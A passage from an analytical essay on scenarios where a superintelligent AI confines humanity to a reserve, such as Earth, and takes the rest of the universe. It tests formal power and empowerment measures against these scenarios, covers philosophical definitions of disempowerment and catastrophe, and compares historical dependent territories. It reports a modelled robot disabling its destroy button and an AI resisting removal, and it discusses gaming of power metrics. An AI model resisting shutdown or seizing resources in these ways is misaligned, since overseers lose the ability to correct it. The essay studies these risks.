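Both measures give the same totals here, because every outcome is certain once the person chooses it. Before the AI, a person can reach 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 combinations, and log₂ 4,096 is 12. In the rich reserve they can reach 32,768, so their measured power rises by 3 bits, even though they have lost all influence outside it. The score doesn't depend on how many outcomes the AI can now choose among. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could also use the measure as a constraint, serving its users in any way that doesn't let aggregate human power decline in the long run. The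 rich reserve would satisfy that constraint.

The score would be lower if people couldn't predict what the AI would do outside. Heitzig and Potham calculate that an outcome which is certain whatever a person does contributes 0 bits, and that a person who faces k equally likely outcomes and can't influence them gets −log₂ k bits when ζ = 2. Four equally likely futures outside would therefore contribute −2 bits, and the rich reserve would score 13, still above 12. Heitzig and Potham suggest reading the 0-bit case as one in which neither the person nor "nature" has any power. In a reserve the AI has power over what happens outside, but the formula still gives 0 bits.

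In the plain reserve, losing the outside lowers the score from 12 bits to 10 if the measure counts all goals. If it counts only goals about the inside, the score is 10 both before and after the loss. The axiom that every state must belong to some goal doesn't prevent this, because a goal such as "the inside is in this condition, whatever happens elsewhere" includes every possible state of the outside. A set of such goals can therefore include every possible state of the world even though none of them is about the outside.

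Measures of empowerment can also leave out the world outside the reserve. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, counts a person's influence only as far as the person can perceive it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a mathematical "sensor" to select the parts of the future state that an agent seeks to control. If the sensor selected only the inside of the reserve, the calculation would exclude everything outside it.

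Even if the measure counts goals about the world outside the reserve, the modeller has to decide how finely to divide them. A modeller who distinguished a thousand ways to arrange a town, but only four things that could happen to the Pacific, would make the town look far more important. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this can distort the result, because some goals come in many more variations than others.

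Many reserves would still score worse than the present on this measure. With ξ = 1, if more than about one person in 4,700 ended up with no power, the total at that time would be lower than before, even if everyone else had gone from 12 bits to 15. A hard transition could also outweigh later gains. If each step is a year, with γ = 0.99 and η = 1.1, the values Heitzig and Potham used in an experiment, a single year in which everyone's power dropped below about 6 bits would outweigh a permanent rise from 12 to 15. An AI that moved eight billion people to Australia could easily fail both tests, but one that left them where they were and took only what lies beyond Earth would pass.

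Deaths are harder to handle. If the sum leaves out people who have died, killing half the population while leaving the survivors' power unchanged would raise P by one bit. If it includes the dead with a power of zero, the total collapses. Heitzig and Potham expect such difficulties, about population ethics and who counts as human, when their measure is applied on a very large scale.

### What the experiments tested

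Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in a small grid with one human, one robot, a key and a locked door. The human wanted to reach a square beyond the door but couldn't unlock it. The robot wasn't told which square, so every open square counted as a possible goal. In the first phase of training, the program learned how the human would pursue each goal. In the second, the robot learned its own behaviour and was rewarded only for the human's power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

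The grid experiment shows that a robot with this objective can give useful help without guessing what a person wants. It doesn't test for a reserve, because the robot had no use for any square and the goals covered the whole grid. The experiment used simple tables, but Heitzig and Potham also describe a version that uses neural networks for larger problems.

They also worked out mathematically what their robot would do in several simple situations. It would limit the number of choices it offered, because people make mistakes when they have too many. If a person gave the wrong command one time in ten, the robot would ask for confirmation before acting. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually leave the first working and disable the second, because destroying it would end its help permanently, not just for a while. In one numerical example, people had 100 bits of power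 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot left the pause button working if the chance that they would press it at each step was below about one in eleven, and it disabled the destroy button unless people were very unlikely to use it. By the same reasoning, an AI that ran a rich reserve would have a motive to stop people from ever getting rid of it, since they would lose the options it provided.

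Ellis and colleagues trained language models to empower programmers. Their method, Empower, teaches an assistant to write the code a programmer would predictably have written next and to stop where the next step becomes hard to predict, leaving the real choices to the programmer. When another language model played the programmer, Empower assistants raised the success rate on hard coding problems by an average of 192 percent compared with assistants given ordinary fine-tuning. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred the Empower assistant to the baseline. Participants accepted about 8 percent of its suggestions, against 6 percent for the baseline, and deleted less of what they accepted.

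These results are encouraging for assistants that leave decisions to people. But the experiment's environment consisted only of a program's text, and the assistant could gain nothing by controlling anything else. Ellis and colleagues recognise that someone could instead train an assistant to empower itself, which would make it seek power in general, but they argue that their own method doesn't carry this risk.

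The experiments in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* come closer to the problem of a reserve, because the assistant's objective leaves out the bystander. In grid worlds with walls and boxes that the assistant could move, the assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of the worlds, depending on the setup. Similarly, an AI whose measure covers only the inside of a reserve would have no reason to leave people anything outside it.

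The same paper points out an advantage of empowerment over measures based only on which states remain possible. A state may remain possible only because somebody else can bring it about, but empowerment counts it only if the person's own actions affect whether it comes about. Guaranteed food deliveries to Australia would therefore not, by themselves, raise anyone's score.

Empowerment and individual power usually agree, but not reliably. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random situations in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. They ranked the situations by empowerment and by a score that rises with individual power. The correlation between the rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Every outcome here was a possible goal, which made agreement more likely. The researchers don't claim that any of the measures would be a safe objective on its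 own, and they warn that a robot maximising goal-based power could game the choice of goals.

### The Earth case with every goal counted

Heitzig and Potham would probably reply that the worked example depends on a badly chosen set of goals. They acknowledge that specifying the goals invites mistakes and manipulation, and they propose treating every possible state of the world as a goal. They could add that an AI with a long enough horizon would take into account the centuries in which people might settle other planets. These changes would prevent an AI from hiding a loss by leaving it out of the goals.

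Suppose that space has four possible futures. Ignoring delay, the repaired formula gives a person a score of log₂(1 + Σ p²), where the 1 stands for the present state and p is the person's chance of reaching each future if they try.

| Who settles the future of space | 1 + Σ p² | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and all four futures are equally likely | 1 + 4 × (¼)² = 1.25 | 0.32 bits |
| The AI, with certainty | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
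| The person | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2.32 bits |

Someone who could choose the future of space would lose 1.32 bits when the AI took over, but hardly anyone can choose it. The formula averages other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have, so from one person's point of view the rest of humanity is mostly a source of chance. An ordinary person would therefore start at about 0.32 bits and gain 0.68 when the AI took space, because the score is higher when the outcome is more certain, even if somebody else decides it. A wider set of goals doesn't fix the problem here and may make the result worse.

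It would probably help more to measure the power of groups by their ability to reach collective goals, an alternative that Heitzig and Potham mention. Humanity together might be able to choose the future of space, so its score would fall from 2.32 bits to 1. This measure is closer to the collective capacity to set goals that Chin and colleagues describe. But Heitzig and Potham only sketch the idea, and it would require a model of how well eight billion people could cooperate.

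The ban on rival AIs would barely lower the score either. One axiom makes individual power independent of what the goals are about, so the formula gives no extra weight to goals that involve building a rival AI or replacing whoever is in charge. If 1% of the goals a person could reach involved a rival, losing that 1% would reduce the score by about 0.01 bits.

A long horizon helps only if the AI is extremely patient. Suppose that without the AI everyone would keep their present power for 500 years and then gain unlimited power by settling other stars. With γ = 0.99 per year, losing that prospect would lower L by −log₂(1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), or about 0.0095 bits. Giving everyone 3 more bits on Earth today would raise L by 3.3 bits, about 350 times as much. The loss would outweigh the gain only if the AI discounted the future by less than about 0.02 percent a year. Heitzig and Potham designed the formulas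 so that extra power for people who already have a lot adds almost nothing to the total. This protects the weakest people, but it also means that even an unlimited future in space can add very little.

Both measures also depend on what the AI is expected to do, not on what it could do. If the AI isn't going to abolish a reserve, the reserve scores the same whether or not the AI could abolish it, provided people behave the same way in both cases. Heitzig and Potham suggest changing this by having the AI assume that at every step there is a small chance it will become corrupted and start minimising human power. It would then have a reason to avoid making people dependent on it or holding so much that a corrupted version of itself could ruin them. In the Earth case, an AI that controlled everything beyond Earth could block the sunlight, so the modification would give the AI a reason not to take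 it all. The strength of that reason would depend on the chance of corruption that the AI's makers chose, and if they chose a small enough chance, the AI would take everything anyway.

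## Whether life in a reserve counts as disempowerment or catastrophe

An AI could increase everyone's measured power on Earth while taking nearly everything people might one day have reached beyond the planet. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether this would be a catastrophe, partly because "disempowerment" and "catastrophe" each have several definitions and partly because they differ on how much the loss would matter.

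### Three ways to lose power

Philosophers distinguish power over people, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from the power to do things oneself. Bales uses this distinction to define three forms of human disempowerment:

- Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power. A basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but they have agreed to it and it helps their careers, so the coach has power over them without dominating them.
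- Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a flourishing daily life, which takes food, shelter, friends and something worth doing.
- Disenfranchisement is humanity losing its influence over the course of civilisation. That influence doesn't have to be democratic. If one human dictator ruled the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be setting its direction.

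The three running cases combine these losses differently.

| | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth case | Slight in daily life, though the AI could take anything it liked | Almost none | Complete beyond Earth, slight on it |
| Continent case | Severe, because the AI moved everyone and controls their supplies | Severe during the move, perhaps less so later | Nearly complete |
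| List case | Present in every matter that the list omits | Depends on what the list omits | Nearly complete, although people still live everywhere |

An AI that could cut off Earth's sunlight has power over everyone there, even if it never uses that power. Bales thinks this would plausibly be domination, but he allows that a sceptic might deny that unused power disempowers anyone, and he concentrates on power that AIs actually exercise. He argues that an AI has most reason to control people if its abilities are in a middle range. A weaker AI couldn't control them, and a much stronger one could do their work better itself and would have little to fear from them. An AI that can hold a galaxy is probably well above that range, though people might still threaten it by building a rival. Bales points out that an AI could remove this kind of threat by denying people a few dangerous technologies,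 much as governments already do, without greatly damaging their daily lives. That may be too optimistic if the AI has to watch every laboratory and private conversation to enforce the ban.

Incapacitation is hardest to judge in the continent case. A Norwegian fisherman who ends up in the Australian interior has lost the life he knew how to live, even if the AI feeds and houses him well. He is incapacitated if he can't build another life there. His grandchildren, who never fished, might not be. In the list case, incapacitation depends on what the list includes and how well the AI runs everything else. People could live very well if the AI ran the hospitals and power stations competently, but if housing wasn't on the list, the AI could put everyone in dormitories.

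### Earth for people and the galaxy for AIs

Bales describes a scenario nearly the same as the Earth case. People keep control of most of Earth's resources and have a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way and use it to build a galaxy-wide civilisation. People still run their own "tiny corner", but they have no say in what happens elsewhere. "Tiny" is accurate, since Earth catches roughly one part in 10²⁰ of the galaxy's starlight.

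He suggests two ways this could come about. AIs with enormous ambitions might care slightly about human flourishing and autonomy, and leave people enough to maintain both. Or people might have very destructive weapons that would survive a first attack, so seizing Earth would not be worth the risk, even to entirely selfish AIs.

Bales calls the outcome disenfranchisement, but he leaves it somewhat open whether it counts as disempowerment, because people could still create a flourishing civilisation. He thinks that the more undesirable the arrangement is, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment.

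He offers some considerations that bear on that judgment, starting with whether the AIs already exist. If they did, had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might be just for them to have more influence, but it wouldn't follow that people should create them in the first place. It also matters whether the AIs build something morally desirable in their part of the galaxy. Finally, morality may be insatiable, meaning that it requires people to devote vast resources to good ends whenever they can. If so, losing the galaxy is a grave moral loss even if nobody on Earth misses it. But if morality requires only a good life for everyone who exists, a well-run Earth might be enough.

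### What the definitions of catastrophe imply

Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, an existential catastrophe happens when "Earth-originating intelligent life" either dies out too early or permanently loses most of its chance of a good future. Two of his categories cover futures in which humanity survives. In permanent stagnation, humanity never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that physics allows. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed.

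The Earth case isn't stagnation on Bostrom's definition, even though people stay on one planet and may not build the most powerful machines. In a passage that appears in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, he explains that by "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the biological species, since nothing of value need be lost if people evolve into something else. The ruling AI is intelligent and comes from Earth, and it would presumably reach technological maturity. Whether the Earth case is a flawed realisation depends on what the AI does with the galaxies. Filling them with paperclips would be a catastrophe, however pleasant life on Earth may be, but filling them with flourishing minds might not be, even though people had no say in it.

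The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He would count new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to as part of humanity. This is narrower than Bostrom's wording in one way, because a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons, and a brilliant AI might be unable to do that. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" locked into a terrible form with little or no value. The Earth case fits this list badly because people on Earth might not live in anything like a dystopia, yet the AI has taken almost all the potential that Ord's definition is meant to protect.

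Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if humanity's "potential" means the best future that remains possible, hardly anything destroys it, because some tiny chance of recovery almost always remains. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that people have a one percent chance of overthrowing. The best possible future is still open to them, but most people would call the dictator's takeover a catastrophe. Similarly, confining people to a reserve could be a catastrophe even if there is a slight chance that the AI will one day hand back the stars. Greaves therefore prefers to work with expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by how likely each is. On this approach, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes a large fraction of the expected value that would be lost if humanity painlessly vanished today to be lost. She suggests that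 "large" could reasonably mean 90 percent or 50 percent.

This makes it possible to work out when the Earth case qualifies. Let the whole future of an Earth in human hands be worth 1, and let the rest of the universe be worth S if someone uses it as well as possible. Let p be the share of S that people could have expected to achieve without the AI, and a the share that the AI is expected to achieve. The fraction of expected value lost is then

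(p − a)S / (1 + pS)

With S at a million, which is probably far too low for anyone who counts every future life equally, the results are as follows.

| What people could have expected to achieve (p) | What the AI is expected to achieve (a) | Fraction of expected value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nothing | 99.9998% |
| 40% | 30% | 25% |
| One ten-millionth | Nothing | 9% |

The first row is a catastrophe by any threshold, and almost as bad as extinction, which loses 100 percent. The second isn't a catastrophe, because the AI does nearly as well with the galaxies as people would have. If it did better, the takeover would count as a gain. The third isn't a catastrophe either, because people had almost no chance of using space well and so lost little when the AI took it. In the first two rows, an AI that took the galaxies would score almost the same whether it made life on Earth miserable or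 wonderful.

Many people would sooner reject the calculation than stop worrying about misery on Earth. It assumes that the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone who lives in it, so a galaxy full of happy people is worth far more than a planet full of them. Greaves notes that the implications are less clear on views where an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. The people who would have lived around other stars will never exist, so on some such views nobody has lost anything. *Existential risk is badly named*, a forum post, suggests separating the risks of extinction and collapse from those of flawed realisation and plateauing, partly because extinction and collapse seem bad according to many more moral theories. The Earth case belongs in the second group, where how bad the outcome is depends more heavily on the moral theory.

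Greaves also gives an example about when the loss happens. A dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent, but ordinary people don't know it is permanent and keep hoping to overthrow it. She would prefer to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that finding out would only be evidence of it. By the same reasoning, if an AI owned everything beyond Earth and people first learned this when it turned back one of their ships in 2300, they would be discovering a loss that had happened centuries earlier.

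Other definitions focus on the loss of power. The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The Earth case is as permanent as extinction, but whether a respondent judges it equally severe depends on whether they think first of the people on Earth or of the galaxies beyond it. Two researchers who expect the same future could therefore give different answers.

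Under the more detailed test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people must have lost their influence over civilisation's long-term course with no realistic way to regain it. A numerous and prosperous population could meet this test. The continent and list cases meet it if people really can't influence the AI. The Earth case meets it if "civilisation" includes what the AI builds in space, but is doubtful if the word means the civilisation that people belong to. The paper adds that the loss must be extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential, which involves value judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The test makes it clearer what must be lost, but doesn't settle the disagreement about the Earth case.

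The paper also holds that a century without recovery would not by itself show that people had lost their influence permanently. Calling the loss permanent would require an explanation of why they would remain unable to recover it. In the Earth case that explanation is fairly easy to give, since the AI holds nearly all the energy and matter and forbids the one technology that might challenge it.

### A ruler who never interferes

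A different objection to reserves doesn't depend on how much people have lost. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with their choices at will. The philosopher Philip Pettit, its best-known living advocate, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. A democratic government can tax people without dominating them if they can contest its decisions.

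Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies this to superintelligence. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if people are lucky the computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that most people who worry about this try to make sure the owner will be kind. He objects that a kind owner's pet is still a pet, even if it has the run of the house, just as a benevolent dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator.

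Sparrow agrees that an AI that asked people what they want and carried out their decisions could be useful. He thinks it would still dominate them, because they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence that stopped listening, the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. Even if an AI never wanted to harm people, he argues, they would still depend on its wishes if it could harm them whenever those wishes changed. People would be free only if the AI *could not* act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with such limits. Fixing its motives in place would also bring back the danger that its idea of people's interests would drift away from their own. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real possibility has strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

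On this view it hardly matters where the boundary runs. People would be dominated in the Earth case, the continent case and the list case, and they would still be dominated if the AI left them a thousand galaxies but could take them back. The objection explains what is wrong with a comfortable reserve, which most definitions of catastrophe don't do well, but not why a small reserve is worse than a large one. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, though, so a republican could say that some reserves are less bad than others.

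In one version of Bales's galaxy scenario, people keep Earth because the AIs are kind, so they depend entirely on that kindness lasting. In the other, they keep it because they could retaliate, which gives them some power over the AIs and forces the AIs to take their interests into account. As far as freedom is concerned, a republican should therefore prefer selfish AIs that people can deter to generous ones that they can't. But deterrence is a poor substitute for being able to remove a government, and the AIs would have strong reason to look for a way around it.

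Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. He argues that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could overthrow. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, even if they believe God is perfectly good. Luck thinks many people will find this hard to accept, and he thinks it's better to give up the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible.

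Luck asks the reader to imagine that people use a friendly AI to transform themselves, become decadent and fearful, and set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. They succeed unless the AI can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. The future in which it stops them is better, though people in it are less free. Luck concludes that people should want to be free, "but not to such an extent" that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons. He compares this with parents, who dominate their children because no one could bring children up well otherwise. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, whom he cites, adds that parents should choose the least dominating arrangement they can.

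This is a good reply to the claim that domination is always unacceptable, but it does much less to justify an AI's power over people in a reserve. Luck's AI intervenes to prevent an atrocity, whereas the AI in the Earth case takes the galaxies because it wants them. Its ban on rivals might protect people from a dangerous machine, but it also protects the AI from competition. If Gheaus's condition applied, the AI could hold only as much power as it needed for people's good, and owning every other star is hard to justify in that way. Parents also expect their children to grow up, and Luck accepts that adults differ from children in ways that matter. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

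A simpler reply is that security and welfare can be worth some domination. Bales thinks that power over someone can benefit them and still be domination, so one has to weigh the harm against the benefit. Many people already live under somebody who could ruin them at will. Sparrow himself mentions that many women and many employees know what it is like to have to anticipate a powerful person's moods. If an AI prevented wars and stopped human rulers from abusing their subjects, a person who had lived under a cruel government might well feel freer, and might be freer in most of the ways that affect daily life. A republican can answer that this person still has a master, though a better one, and that they could have hoped to outlive the cruel ruler but not the AI.

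### How much the lost future matters

Soares argued that whether an AI leaves people alive matters little compared with who gets the resources of the wider universe. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, objected that most people care far more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling the public AI will almost certainly kill everyone, while mainly meaning that humanity will lose the universe, misleads people about what they care about most. He compared this with climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares agreed that he shouldn't say people would die if he meant that an AI would confine them to the solar system forever with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

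Christiano agreed with Shulman about what most people care about, but he didn't treat losing control of the future as trivial. He guessed that losing control with a 50 percent chance of death is about 70 percent as alarming as losing control with a 90 percent chance. If c is how alarming the loss of control is by itself, certain death counts as 1, and the two simply add, then

c + 0.5 = 0.7(c + 0.9)

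which gives c ≈ 0.43. It was an offhand comparison and people's alarm may not add up so neatly. But on these numbers a future in which everyone survives in a reserve would still be nearly half as alarming as certain death.

Another participant in the discussion worried that Christiano's way of talking about AI kindness would make people too relaxed, because an AI with a slight wish to help people could also have other slight wishes about them that were much less pleasant. On the hopeful picture, an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to people might let them live long and happy lives in a small utopia. A trillionth of the stars in the reachable universe would be about 400 million, or one for every 20 people alive today. Most people would probably think that almost as good as keeping everything, and might prefer it to a long pause in AI development during which they would die of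 old age.

Nesov expects people to survive in comfort but calls the result permanent disempowerment, because they could never catch up with the AIs. A comment under *Sanctuary for Humans*, a forum post about keeping Earth for people, separates two levels of success. At the lower level humanity survives, and at the higher one it also keeps control of the future. An AI that was slightly kind but otherwise badly aligned would achieve only the lower level.

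The two sides seem to agree on most of the facts about such a future, and disagree mainly about whose interests to count and how much a vast future should add. For people alive now who expect an ordinary lifespan, Earth is more than enough, and they understandably fear death much more than the loss of Andromeda. Someone who counts every possible future person equally will find that the galaxies outweigh everything else, as in Greaves's formula. Advanced medicine could weaken the first position by making ordinary lifespans much longer, since anyone who hopes to be alive when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable has a selfish reason to want somewhere else to go.

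A person can think extinction is much worse than life in a reserve and still consider the reserve a disaster. This ranking matters mostly when people have to choose between risks, for example if a policy would make extinction less likely but a reserve more likely.

### Reserves that people choose

*Sanctuary for Humans* argues for a reserve that people would set up themselves. It assumes that AI safety work succeeds and people decide what happens to the universe. They could fill it with biological humans much like themselves, or with something stranger, such as digital minds. The post suggests that the stranger future might be far better, because virtual lives may be as valuable as physical ones and use so few resources that there could be thousands or millions of times as many.

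People may find it hard to consider this fairly because they will suspect that the argument ends with someone replacing them. So the post proposes promising in advance that everyone now alive can stay on Earth, or in the solar system, for ever, and that nobody will put the place to any other use. Once people know they are safe, they can think more clearly about the rest. The post estimates that there might be a septillion (10²⁴) star systems to decide about, so reserving one would give up very little even if it turned out to be a waste.

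Its commenters doubted whether people are ready to decide about the others. One wanted each person to have a say in shaping a share of the universe. Another asked what would happen if someone who believes the stars are fake controlled a galaxy, or if the owner of a share wanted to torture copies of a hated politician. The first replied that a few general laws could forbid the worst uses, and that people would have an immense time to become wiser and could rent out their shares until then. So people who chose a reserve would still have to make the harder decision about what lies outside it.

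This reserve could have the same boundary as the Earth case and might leave people with the same lives. Whether it is acceptable depends on several things that the boundary doesn't show.

The most obvious reason not to count life in a reserve as disempowerment is that people agreed to it. Carlsmith wouldn't call it a loss of control if people gave up power voluntarily. But agreement counts for less if an AI wrote the proposal and left out the alternatives, as in the vote on energy plans, or if people agreed because they couldn't resist. In a debate about whether AIs would bargain with people or fight them, one participant pointed out that people who made peace with much stronger AIs couldn't know whether the AIs would take everything later. Accepting a reserve on those terms would be closer to surrendering than to choosing freely.

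It also matters who has the final say afterwards. In the table, each form of disempowerment is judged after the boundary exists.

| Who drew the boundary | Who can move it | Domination | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | No | No, because they can change their minds |
| People | The AI | Yes | Yes, once they have handed over the rest |
| The AI | People | No | No, although they were when the AI drew it |
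| The AI | The AI | Yes | Yes |

The second row is a problem for supporters of a voluntary reserve. People may have shaped the rest of the universe by leaving instructions for it, and Bales allows that humans could in a sense direct civilisation after their extinction if AIs carried out a human plan. But people can't revise their instructions once they have no power over those who follow them. A republican would say that such people have chosen their master, and that this doesn't make the master any less able to interfere with them.

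How the boundary came about still matters for what lies beyond it. People would be more likely to value the result if they had thought carefully about how to use the galaxies than if an AI with unrelated goals had taken them. In the first case, *a* in Greaves's formula would be high, and the expected loss small or even negative. Ord's broad use of "humanity" supports a similar conclusion. If the minds outside the reserve were descendants of people, or moral agents whom people had deliberately created, humanity in that sense would still hold the universe, although the residents of Earth wouldn't.

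Greaves thinks one might reasonably decline to call it an existential catastrophe if people could settle space but never did, because nothing has happened. An event that made settlement much less likely, however, could be one. So an AI's seizure of space could be a catastrophe even though humanity staying on Earth by default might not be, and even if both left people with the same planet and the same population. Giving space away for ever falls between the two, because it is an event that closes off the future as thoroughly as a seizure would, but people would have done it to themselves.

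People who choose to live in a reserve also make that choice for everyone born later. Suppose that people vote in 2040 to keep only Earth, and a child is born there in 2100. She had no vote, but children today also have no vote on the borders and constitutions they inherit. What she can do about it depends on who has the final say. If people kept it, she can grow up, campaign to reopen the decision, and perhaps leave. If they gave it to an AI, she has no more say over the boundary than a child born after an AI seized everything beyond Earth.

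## What past reserves and dependent territories show

No community has lived under a ruling AI, but many have governed themselves on land that a much stronger state could take back. Their history is the closest evidence we have of how a reserve would fare over several generations. The stronger side was always human, so this history is a better guide to some dangers than to others.

### Promises that one side could change

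By 1828 the Cherokees had a written constitution, courts, schools and a code of laws, in a territory the United States had guaranteed them by treaty. In December 1828 and December 1829, Georgia passed laws that divided the territory among its own counties and annulled Cherokee law. In their complaint, printed in the official report of *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia*, the Cherokees said they had repeatedly given up land until 1819, when they resolved to cede no more. They asked the president for protection, and he replied that he had no power to protect them against Georgia's laws.

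So the Cherokees sued. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that they were a state, capable of governing themselves. But he held that they were not a *foreign* state, and only a foreign state could bring such a case. He called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States with that of a ward to a guardian. He also noted that each treaty had taken some of their land and guaranteed the rest. A year later, in a second case, the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government still removed the Cherokees to the West in 1838, under a treaty that only a small minority had signed, and thousands died.

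The Kiowas and Comanches had a safeguard that looks much better. Under their treaty of 1867, no sale of their shared land was valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. In 1892, American commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to split up the reservation and sell most of it. The government's local agent certified that there were 562 adult men, so 422 signatures would have been enough. A later payment roll listed 639 men aged 21 or over, and by that count the agreement was more than 20 signatures short. The tribes also said that interpreters had promised them $2.50 an acre when the agreement gave them about a dollar. In 1899 a council of 571 men asked Congress not to carry out the agreement. Congress carried it out the next year, after changing the terms without asking the tribes again.

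In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty, so it didn't decide whether there had been enough signatures or any fraud. It reasoned that the three-quarters rule couldn't be allowed to stop Congress from acting "in a possible emergency". It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith, refused to look into its motives, and told the tribes to take any complaint to Congress. By then settlers had been free to claim the land for more than a year. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025), Kiowa landholdings fell by over 90 percent between 1887 and 1934, and in 1955 a federal commission awarded the Kiowas, Comanches and Plains Apaches $2 million for land taken illegally.

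A charter for Australia could contain the same three-quarters rule and fail in the same way. The stronger side drafted the agreement, hired the interpreters, counted the voters and decided whether the rule applied. An AI could do all of this without lying if it decided in good faith that an emergency had arisen.

The Court's view of dependence is also worrying. It quoted an earlier decision that said the tribes relied on the United States largely for their daily food. That decision admitted that the government's own dealings had caused much of their weakness, but concluded that the weakness gave the government a duty to protect them, "and with it the power". An AI that had moved eight billion people to Australia and was feeding them could use the same argument to justify overruling their parliament.

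### How the land shrank

The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, divided reservations into private plots, usually of 160 acres or less. Its supporters believed that private property would "civilize" Native Americans, according to the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus*. The government declared the remaining land surplus. It sold some of this land and paid the tribes for it, and opened the rest to settlers. According to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page by the US emergency management agency, Native American land fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, mostly through the loss of surplus land. The area shrank from about the size of France to slightly less than that of Great Britain.

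Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* gives slightly different annual figures, 136.4 million acres in 1887 and 49.4 million in 1934. About 60 percent of the loss came in the first eight years, so the tribes had little time to learn how the new system worked before most of the loss had happened. The land had also been shrinking before the act, by 19 million acres between 1881 and 1887.

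Congress also used allotment to get around a refusal to sell. In 1894 a federal commission reported that the Creek Nation would not give up any of its land "under any circumstances". Congress then stopped pressing for a sale and turned to dividing the land among individual Creeks, who could sell their plots after some years. Once land belongs to thousands of separate owners, a buyer can deal with them one at a time, without the nation's consent. Tegmark worried that people in a human-only zone would sell it field by field. The Creeks' experience suggests that an AI could bring this about by changing who owned the fields.

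Congress ended allotment in 1934. In Butler and Gutmann's figures, total Indian land stayed between about 52 and 58 million acres from 1939 to 1985. The losses stopped mainly because the government changed its policy, and the tribes still had no power to prevent a reversal.

### Water that the agreement left out

A reserve can keep all its land and still lose what makes the land useful. The Fort Belknap reservation in Montana dates from 1888, when several tribes gave up a much larger area. Its northern boundary was the Milk River. Settlers upstream dammed the river and diverted the water, pointing out that the agreement reserved land and didn't mention water.

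The Supreme Court ruled against the settlers in *Winters v. United States* (1908), holding that the reservation came with a right to water even though the agreement did not state one. The land was dry and, without irrigation, "practically valueless". The agreement's purpose was to let the tribes live there by farming and raising cattle, and the Court found it hard to believe that they had given up the water they needed for this. It also applied a rule that courts should read ambiguities in such agreements from the Indians' standpoint.

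So an interpreter who reads a charter by its purpose can fill a gap in it. But in this case the United States sued private settlers on the tribes' behalf. If a ruling AI diverted a reserve's river, it would be both the reserve's guardian and the party taking the water.

The right to water was also limited. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Navajo treaty of 1868 reserved the water the reservation needed but did not oblige the government to take steps to secure it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Arizona v. Navajo Nation*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it "unsurprising" that a treaty from 1868 didn't meet all the Navajos' needs 155 years later, Cronkite News' *Supreme Court says treaty does not require feds to secure Navajo water* (2023) reports. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the Navajos were asking only that the government identify the water rights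 it held for them and correct any misuse of those rights. An AI could similarly agree that people in Australia were entitled to medicines, but leave them to make the medicines without the factories and raw materials of other continents.

### The promise that survived

The Creeks, now also called the Muscogee Nation, lost most of what the United States had promised them, as *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) recounts.

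| Year | What the US government did |
|---|---|
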